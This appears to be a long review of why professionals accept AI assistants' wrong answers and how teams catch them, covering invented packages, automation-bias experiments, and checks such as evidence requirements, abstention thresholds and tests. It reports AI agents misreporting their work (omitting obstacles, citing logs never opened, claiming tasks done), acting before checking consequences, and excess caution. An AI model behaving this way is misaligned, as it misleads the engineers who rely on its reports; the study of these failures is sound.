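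Four reasoning failures were the clearest warning signs of a wrong answer: settling on one explanation too early, repeating the same reasoning without progress, picking evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after new evidence contradicted it. When any of these was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. This is a correlation, and hard cases may well cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

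Even the best model, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters, had the right component and fault type among its top three guesses in only 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. The six models were small or old even when the study appeared, because the researchers wanted models that companies could run on their own machines. The figures remain relevant to companies that still do so.

For everyone else, some of the findings are out of date. In this study, letting a model investigate step by step often gave no better diagnoses than handing it all the alerts at once, and the smallest models did far worse with the extra work. But among the 2026 models tested by Bi and colleagues, those that could query the data themselves beat those that received a single package of evidence. The kinds of mistake the study found are still more relevant than its error rates. Ignored evidence and premature conclusions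 also appear in the failed investigations of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Invented packages and functions

Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist.

In a study published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models generate 576,000 code samples and checked the packages named in them against registry lists. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. In all, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

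Those models date from 2023 and 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer ones in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November:

| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of all responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
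| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share of responses containing an invented package but the highest share of package mentions that are invented. It declined or failed to produce usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which lowers the first share but not the second, because a response without code can't contain an invented package. Developers can use the share of responses to estimate how often a request will produce an invented package, and the share of mentions to judge how far to trust a package name the model gives them. Both shares depend heavily on the programming language. Between 3.9% and 5.9% of Python responses contained an invented package, compared with about 1% or less for JavaScript.

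Commercial models probably haven't improved since 2024, although they appear to have improved slightly. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper used fixed package lists, a looser method that Spracklen and colleagues had also used, and gave rates of roughly 4.6% to 6.1%, about level with the commercial average for 2024. About a fifth of the packages counted as invented turned out to be miscounted. Many were correct code, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for use. For example, programmers install scikit-image but write "skimage" in their code. The real change is that a leading open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now invents packages no more often than the closed ones.

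Small models run on a developer's own machine still seem to do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 of the 823 package names that these models produced. Half of the flagged names, about 11% of the total, did not exist on PyPI, among them "sklearn-ai" and "pyyamlplus". The other half existed but looked suspicious, often because they resembled a better-known package. The prompts differed from Churilov's, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

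An invented package usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer notices, but somebody may have registered the name and put malicious code behind it. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it. All five models invented the same 104 names, so asking a second model is not a reliable check.

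These counts leave out invented functions, where the model calls a function that doesn't exist in a real package. Such a mistake normally causes an error when that line runs. If the line seldom runs, as with code that handles a failed payment, the error may first appear during an incident. An agent that installs packages and tests its code can catch many invented packages and functions. Churilov's models couldn't do this, so such an agent should leave fewer of these errors in the finished code.

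### What a hallucination rate is a share of

General hallucination scores have the same problem with denominators, and it can change a model's apparent reliability completely. The SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues are a convenient example. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, while o4-mini answered nearly all of them, and from their results one can calculate three different "hallucination rates":

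| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 21% | 77% |
| questions the model tried to answer | 57% | 79% |
| questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

All three measures are in use. Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure the overall amount of false information, but a model can lower this figure by declining more questions. The share of attempted questions matters most to somebody who has an answer and wants to know whether to believe it. Even the cautious GPT-5-mini got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. The 97% for o4-mini therefore means that it almost always guessed in those cases, though readers often misread such figures as the share of a model's answers that were false.

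Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones will have different scores. The questions are deliberately hard and the models had no search engine, so these percentages don't predict how often an assistant will be wrong about a command that thousands of web pages explain. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same test with the same denominator.

### False reports about the assistant's own work

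When an assistant falsely reports that it has finished a task, the error is harder to catch than a wrong answer about the system. This is because the engineer often reads only the report, and a plausible report of a successful repair looks the same whether or not the repair took place.

Leaving something out can mislead just as badly. In November 2026, OpenAI announced its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models and compared them with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they were more likely to omit any mention of an obstacle that had stopped them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much rarer. These current models are stronger overall than their predecessor, so greater ability evidently does not bring fuller reporting. The tests were designed to provoke the problem, so they don't show how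 often it occurs in ordinary work.

Agents also make this kind of error when they diagnose faults. Two of the failures that Riddell and colleagues catalogued are citing alerts or logs that were never in the data and treating a tool's imagined output as real. An engineer who reads "the logs confirm a memory fault" will assume that the agent opened the logs. The agents in Cloud-OpsBench that named the right cause without checking it did something close to this, because a confident diagnosis implies that they had finished investigating.

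### Invented citations in court

Law has the best-documented record of wrong answers that professionals passed on as fact. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of cases in which a court dealt with AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 entries by November 2025. These cases are well documented because citations are easy to check and opposing lawyers have good reason to check them. A wrong diagnosis that an engineer corrects during an outage leaves no such record. The database can't give an error rate, because it counts only the filings that somebody caught and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It does show that hundreds of people submitted invented sources to courts, including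 professionals required to verify their sources and people representing themselves.

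## Why do professionals accept wrong answers?

Professionals accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes effort every time and only occasionally finds an error. When an assistant writes fluently and has been right before, they have little reason to check. In several experiments where researchers planted errors in AI advice, most people who saw the wrong advice followed it, including some who would have got the answer right on their own.

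### Bias, complacency, fluency and haste

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. An engineer makes an error of commission if she restarts the database because the assistant identified it as the cause, even though the log in front of her is full of certificate errors. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't check the certificate because the assistant didn't mention it.

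Complacency is a loss of watchfulness after a machine has worked well for a while. People stop checking its answers, even when the evidence against a wrong one may be one click away. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues built up trust on purpose. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Right suggestions help, which accounts for part of each gap, so the harm compared with reading unaided is smaller than the gap. Still, ten correct suggestions is a very short record, and an assistant in an operations team may build up thousands.

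Fluent wording probably makes professionals more likely to accept wrong answers, because a model's wrong answers sound as sure as its right ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this a "fluency trap". But *Augmentation or erosion* notes that none of the studies it covers tested the effect directly, so it is unclear how much of professionals' trust comes from the wording.

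Time pressure makes any check harder to fit in. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They counted each developer's steps (n) from recordings and used a model to estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI (m). The offloading score is (m − n)/m, so somebody who takes 11 steps instead of 20 scores 0.45. The average was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, and the developers with one hour reused more of the AI's output directly. This shows that people in a hurry hand over more work, but not that they let more errors through.

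### Experiments with wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. Shaw and Nave tested for it with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

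In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the obvious but wrong answer to others. People consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could consult the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

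The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because many people would have reached the chatbot's wrong answer unaided. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure. In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit made them worse at solving puzzles alone, but they followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without).

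Wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline any question. The researchers chose hard questions on which the AI was usually wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people without AI declined 44% of the time and had an accuracy of 27%, while people with AI declined 3% of the time and had an accuracy of 9%. Users apparently copy the models' tendency to guess.

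These participants had little at stake and no special training, but doctors also accept wrong answers. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into its suggestions for some of the physicians, who scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. The course didn't fully protect them, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

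*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested advice that came with sources. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians answered a question alone, then read an AI's answer and its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

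The citations strongly affected which wrong answers physicians accepted. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if no citation seemed to support the AI's error, but only 34.8% of the time if one did. These percentages come from only 48 decisions, so they are imprecise, but the gap between them is large. An engineer who receives a wrong diagnosis with a link to a real log line is in much the same position.

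Experimenters plant errors in a third to a half of cases, far more than a good product would make. With an accurate assistant, over-reliance does much less damage on average. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial of an AI for lung tissue in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing its advice in only 0.6% of observations. But they saw so few wrong suggestions that the trial doesn't show they would have caught one. Frequent errors may also make people more careful, so the experiments may underestimate how readily professionals accept an occasional error.

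### Code review

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change before it goes into the shared program. Teams are supposed to catch an assistant's mistakes at this stage, and many now also use an assistant for some of the reviewing.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared 72 reviews in which 29 developers looked for bugs planted in small programs. Some developers reviewed from scratch, while others started from a review by ChatGPT, which had found 42% of the bugs on average. Both groups found a median of 50%. The developers with ChatGPT kept most of the issues it had raised and looked mainly at the lines it had commented on. They found hardly any further bugs, which is an error of omission. Their reviews were longer, but the extra issues were mostly minor, and the researchers found no significant time savings.

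Results from a 2024 model can't reliably show how many bugs an assistant finds today. The effect on attention is more likely to last, because it depends on the reader. It also helps developers when the assistant is thorough. A third group started from a review that listed every planted bug, and they usually kept the full list.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) found that people accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Its 385 participants were asked to accept or reject a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as the work of an AI or a human had no statistically supported effect.

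Programmers describe themselves as warier than this. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, of whom 64.9% trusted AI-written changes less at first and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human's. The survey and the experiment could both be right, because respondents had whole changes in mind, while the experiment tested a single revision with a label on it. But people may also describe the review they think they ought to do. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence from code repositories that many agent-written changes receive no human review.

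### What people say about their own checking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI at work. All the workers used AI tools at least once a week, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

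The survey can't establish that AI weakens thinking, although this finding is often taken as proof. Someone who asks for a routine email may be right to trust the AI and think little about the result. Self-reports can show which tasks people believe they check and what reasons they give, but not whether the checks found anything, and people can't report answers they accepted without noticing. In the experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, the hurried developers handed much more work to AI, yet the two groups rated their own mental effort almost the same (3.63 and 3.56).

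In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked students and staff at a German institute whether they could verify an AI's answers. They ran the survey three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants, and included four mathematical problems of rising difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest, the share who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who were right. The share who thought they could prove their answer was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it, so some people trusted answers they didn't think they could prove.

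That finding is plausible, but the study gives it only weak support. The participants were volunteers, some left and others joined between waves, and the study had no group without AI and no statistical tests. The researchers asked about belief and proof only if a participant had used ChatGPT, so the gaps may come from comparing different people. The study also can't show that AI caused any change over the six months. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the study a pilot.

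### When a check pays

Accepting an answer unchecked is sometimes the right decision. Shaw and Nave point out that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" if the system is better than the person, as *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) reports. Whether to check depends on the chance that the answer is wrong (e), the chance that the check finds the error if there is one (d), the loss if the error gets through (L) and the cost of the check (c). A check pays when

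e × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that the check prevents. Suppose a check finds 80% of errors, an error costs $10,000 and the check costs $50 of an engineer's time. The check is worth making if e is above 50/(0.8 × 10,000) = 0.00625, or one wrong answer in 160. The best model that Bi and colleagues tested on simulated faults had an error rate of 13%. At that rate, the check prevents an average loss of $1,040, far more than the $50 it costs.

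If the assistant improves until only 0.5% of its answers are wrong, the same check prevents an average loss of $40 per answer, which is less than the $50 it costs. Over 1,000 answers, an engineer who never checks loses $50,000 to five errors, while one who always checks spends $50,000 on checking and still loses $10,000 to the one error she misses. Never checking therefore costs $10,000 less overall, even though each of the five errors will look like negligence afterwards.

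People also stop checking when they should continue. Suppose an error costs $1 million and the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers. Each check now prevents an average loss of $800, 16 times what the check costs. But only one check in 1,250 finds an error, so an engineer who checks ten answers a day will take an average of 125 days to find her first. Until then, checking looks like a waste of time. She also has to estimate the error rate, e, from experience, and there is a 61% chance that 500 answers in a row will be right. After that, she could easily conclude that the assistant doesn't make mistakes.

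The company bears most of the loss, but the engineer has to do the checking, perhaps at two in the morning. If she counts the $1 million as $10,000 because it isn't her money, her threshold for checking goes back up to 0.625%, and she skips a check that the company would want her to make.

The calculation changes again during an outage. Suppose the outage costs $500 a minute and a wrong diagnosis wastes thirty minutes, or $15,000. If d, the chance that a check finds the error, is still 0.8, a ten-minute check costs $5,000 and is worth running only if the diagnosis has more than a 42% chance of being wrong. A one-minute check with the same d is worth running if that chance is above about 4%. Under pressure, it is therefore reasonable to refuse a long check, but it helps to have a short one ready, such as a single query that would give a different result if the diagnosis were false.

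The formula depends on an accurate estimate of d, which people probably set too high. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, judging the citations served as a rough check. The physician was right and the AI wrong in 48 decisions, and in 25 of these the physician found no supporting citation, which makes d about 0.52. In complex code, d is presumably lower, and it falls further if the person loses the skill to check.

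### Rejecting good advice

Engineers can also make the opposite error and reject a correct answer. This gets less attention because incident reviews rarely cover correct diagnoses that an engineer ignored, but it can do just as much harm, since the outage continues while the engineer looks for another cause.

Failing to accept a correct AI answer was the more common error among the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 64.3% of cases. They stayed wrong in the other 61 cases, while they gave up a right answer of their own in 23. When no citation seemed to support the AI's correct answer, they adopted it only 34% of the time.

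Doctors' failure to use good advice may also explain why giving them a strong model can help so little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. The doctors may have ignored its advice or asked it the wrong questions. Either way, simply telling people to be more suspicious of AI is a poor remedy, because they will reject some good answers as well as some bad ones. If the assistant is usually right, they may reject more good answers than bad.

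### Remedies aimed at people

Explanations have had mixed results in helping people spot AI errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the advice didn't remove the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But in at least one controlled test, written reasoning helped physicians correct a model's mistakes. Explanations probably help when they make an error easier to see and do harm when they only make the answer more persuasive. For example, an engineer can rerun the query behind a diagnosis if the assistant includes it, but has nothing to rerun if the assistant gives only a paragraph of confident reasoning.

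The evidence for confidence displays is better. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained serious planted errors in three. A comparison group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

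The ratings came from three models of different families, which matters because an assistant's own stated confidence is often unreliable. Such a display replaces the formula's single average e with an estimate for each answer. Suppose 0.5% of answers are wrong, and all of the wrong ones are among the 10% with a red light. Then 5% of the red-light answers are wrong, and a $50 check on one of them prevents $400 of loss on average. The engineer can leave the other answers unchecked. Real lights won't sort answers this accurately, and a green light on a wrong answer could well make people check less than they would with no light.

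Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recommends this for code review, so that the AI's comments don't determine where the reviewer looks. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) likewise concludes that AI review works as an extra check after a human one, because the two find different problems.

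Committing first preserves an independent opinion, but people may not stick to it. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first, and many still abandoned right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, AI improved doctors' diagnoses over conventional resources whether it gave the first or second opinion. The order may therefore matter less than supporters of committing first expect. The method also loses most of the time the assistant would have saved, because the person still has to do the whole task. It makes sense before deleting a database, where an approval gate already makes somebody stop, but hardly for every routine alert.

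Rewards combined with immediate feedback are the only remedy here that clearly led people both to reject more wrong advice and to follow more right advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed its right advice slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The experiment didn't test the money and the feedback separately, and even the people who received both accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

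Engineers seldom get feedback that fast. A wrong diagnosis may come to light days later, or never if the fault goes away by itself. A team could provide some of the missing feedback by reviewing last month's diagnoses and telling the engineers which were wrong, including those that did no damage.

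## How can wrong answers be prevented or caught before anyone acts on them?

Teams can prevent some wrong answers by giving the assistant current documents and live data. They can catch others by requiring evidence for each diagnosis, withholding doubtful answers and running the code it writes. A second model used as a reviewer catches fewer errors than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. Every measure misses some errors, and teams can find out which ones by testing the assistant on their own past incidents.

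### Supplying current documents

Retrieval is the usual way to supply facts that a model never learned. Before the model answers, software searches the company's documents for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. If an engineer asks who owns the payments database, the answer is then based on the team directory instead of a guess.

Knowledge of a particular system seems to improve diagnosis. In *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested general coding agents with four models on two public sets of faults. On average, the agents named the right cause in 36.1% of cases. One agent blamed a network-error counter that was always noisy under load, when the real cause was an overloaded processor. When the researchers gave the agents a profile of the system, lessons from earlier diagnoses and diagnostic tools, average accuracy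 rose to 59.0%.

Retrieval makes answers worse when the documents are out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform policy in which the official answer had changed. They then gave models an outdated document with questions the models had answered correctly without it. In one test, the outdated documents turned 30% of a Llama model's right answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Software questions were the least affected, at 17% to 35% with that instruction. The models followed current documents 97% to 100% of the time, so they use documents well but are bad at noticing when one is out of date. An outdated internal wiki page was part of an incident at Amazon covered in the next section.

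Adding dates to the documents helped only a little, but stating when the advice had stopped applying helped far more. When a small table gave this information, the two largest models in that test switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. A team can therefore mark a runbook as valid only until a certain migration, but somebody has to remember to do it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 356 code repositories that flagged possibly outdated references in the agent instructions of 23%. For facts that change often, such as a connection limit, having the assistant query the live system is safer.

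### Requiring evidence for each diagnosis

A team can also require the assistant to cite the logs or measurements behind its diagnosis. The assistant in *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) has to refer to each piece of evidence by number, list any data it could not get, and write "Unknown" where it has no evidence. A separate program checks the report before anyone sees it. If a service keeps crashing, for example, the program rejects any diagnosis made without fetching both the service's state and its logs, and sends the assistant back to look for what is missing.

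The assistant named the right cause for all ten faults the researchers introduced. Ten faults are too few to rule out an error rate of about one in four, so the result is encouraging but preliminary. Six on-call engineers who discussed the tool with the researchers trusted its diagnoses but doubted its suggested repairs.

The program in *ARGUS* checks that the assistant fetched the right kinds of evidence, but not that the evidence supports the conclusion. *GSAR* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which a second model sorts every claim in a report by whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it, adds to it or is missing. Engineers can do a similar check by hand with Riddell and colleagues' checklist for grading diagnoses. Its questions include whether the supposed cause came before the symptom, whether a plausible mechanism connects them, and whether the evidence would look different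 if another explanation were true.

*Beyond Fault Localization* tests such rules on a larger scale by adding two aids to an existing agent and running it on 400 incidents. One aid gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query. The other makes it audit its own investigation and reconcile its answer with the evidence. Together they raised the share of incidents in which the agent named the right component from 43.5% to 52.5%, and raised the cost from $0.09 to $0.16 per incident. The overview alone added 4.5 percentage points for about one cent more per incident, and the audit alone added 4.1 points for about eight cents more.

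In a second set of incidents, the aids did not significantly change how often agents misunderstood what a measurement meant, which happened in 11.8% of runs without them and 13.6% with them. A link to a real log line does not prevent an error if the agent misreads the line. The link may make the error more convincing, as apparently supportive citations did for the dermatology physicians in the previous section.

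### Withholding doubtful answers

Models guess partly because most tests reward guessing, so the software around a model may have to withhold uncertain answers. The team sets a confidence threshold, and any answer below it goes to a person. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports how a system's accuracy changed as it answered fewer decisions, keeping those it was most confident about. The last two columns of the table convert its results to counts per 1,000 decisions.

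| Share answered | Accuracy of answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76.4% | 236 | 0 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 180 | 44 |
| 75% | 83.9% | 121 | 135 |
| 50% | 90.8% | 46 | 310 |
| 25% | 97.6% | 6 | 520 |

As the threshold rises, people have to make more decisions for each error removed. Reducing the share of decisions left to the AI from 100% to 90% removes 56 errors and gives people 100 more decisions, or about two per error. Reducing it from 50% to 25% removes 40 errors and gives people 250 more decisions, or about six per error.

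Thresholds also work less well when an answer requires several decisions. When the same system had to be at least 80% confident in all five decisions about a case, it could answer only 11 cases (5.5%), and about 15% of the decisions in those cases were still wrong.

With some models, a confidence threshold lowers the accuracy of the answers that pass it. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 general test questions and asked whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all questions and on 98.7% of the 30% it was most confident about. On the same comparison, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, because it tended to be confident about its wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, and about 94% were right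 among both those it kept and those it withdrew. A team should therefore check a model's confidence on questions with known answers before relying on a threshold, and again whenever it changes the model.

In an investigation, the assistant must also judge whether it has enough evidence to name a cause. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) tested this in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, using official reports about aircraft accidents, vehicle defects and similar events. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of cases, but it also named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that investigators had left undetermined. A small model trained to be careful left 93.5% of the undetermined cases open but reached a conclusion in only 44.9% of the cases that had one. Further training that rewarded only the decision whether to conclude lowered the first figure to 85.4% and raised the second to 81.2%, so much of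 the excess caution was avoidable.

An agent that can act has to abstain before it does harm. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models pairs of nearly identical tasks, one safe to carry out and one with a reason to stop. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then reported that they could not rebook it.

### Running the code and restricting packages

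Code is easier to check than prose because a computer can run it. Automated tests feed the program known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can catch an error even when the assistant's explanation is convincing. They are also a good way to catch false reports that a task is complete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an evaluation in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks.

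Tests catch only the mistakes they cover. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite a study in which 29.6% of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. Not every difference is an error, but in another study they cite, stricter tests rejected about one in five of the top agents' fixes that the original tests had accepted.

A test can also appear to pass without running. Mehtiyev and colleagues gave coding agents an instruction file with an outdated test command, which pointed to a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the command in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents had passed its output through a second program that finished normally, so the computer reported success. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the repair ran no tests in 19 of 40 runs. The agents usually noticed and recovered, which took Sonnet about two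 extra steps per run, but none corrected the instruction file. Teams can easily guard against this by treating any check that runs no tests as a failure.

Engineers can also test a diagnosis on a copy of the system. If the assistant blames a connection limit of ten, they can restore the old limit on the copy and see whether the errors stop. This takes minutes that a team may not have during an outage, and a realistic copy is expensive to maintain. Some faults appear only under real traffic.

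A company can block packages that an AI assistant has invented by keeping its own registry of approved packages and setting its computers to refuse to install anything else. Checking only that a package exists is less safe, because somebody may have registered the invented name to spread malware. The registry doesn't catch invented functions in approved packages, or a real package that is wrong for the job. Its main drawback is delay, since somebody has to review each new package before a developer can use it.

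### Asking a second model

A second model can read an answer and accept or reject it. This is quick and cheap, but it helps only if the second model recognises the first one's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept the same false claim:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

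Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose that out of 1,000 false claims, the assistant accepts 100 and the checker accepts 50. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 5 of the assistant's 100 errors. With a correlation of 0.25, the value the researchers report for models' written answers, it misses 21. If the errors overlap as much as possible, it misses 50.

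In tests of 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The tests contained many false claims, so the share should be lower for an assistant that is usually right. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but had almost no effect on how often both were wrong. When one model checks another's answers, the checker's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, which gives reason to doubt that progress will solve the problem.

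Using more models to check an answer quickly brings diminishing returns. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judging the same answers provided about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, and the best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges provided only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones, but the panel still did better than any single judge. A small panel may therefore be worth using, but adding many more judges probably isn't.

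Agents that work as a team can also review one another, but a team can still do worse than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight coding agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a budget too small to meet it, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower with the team's program than with a single agent's.

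The researchers tried assigning a reviewer to each coder, having the coders review one another and having the manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, worked better. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher than with an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to about 32 points and made it more consistent across models.

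The likely reason is that agents in ordinary teams kept to their own part of the work. They were less likely to test the complete program or repair problems they found. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they measured a choice between safety and cost, not wrong diagnoses. Still, their results suggest that it is better to give one checker responsibility for the final result and the means to test it than to ask several to comment on its parts.

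### Testing on past incidents

A team can test how an assistant will do on its own systems, which published tests can't show, by replaying incidents whose causes it already knows. For each incident, the team restores the logs and measurements as they stood when the alert went off and removes everything people wrote afterwards, since a later review or an updated runbook may contain the answer. It then runs the assistant several times on each incident and counts right, wrong and withheld answers separately. ITOps Times recommends repeating the test after any change to the agent's logic, and running a new agent alongside the existing process before anyone sees its conclusions.

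An assistant can score well on old incidents without using the evidence. In the study by Bi, Wang and Ma, most aviation and vehicle cases ended without a known cause, while most cases from the other agencies ended with one. Deciding whether to name a cause based only on where the case came from was correct about 83% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of case, which was as good as the best model. Similarly, if bad releases caused nearly every past checkout failure, an assistant can do well by always blaming the latest release. The team should therefore compare its assistant with that rule.

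Another test is to delete the decisive evidence and see whether the AI's answer changes. When researchers removed this evidence in 23 cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash still named a cause 93% of the time.

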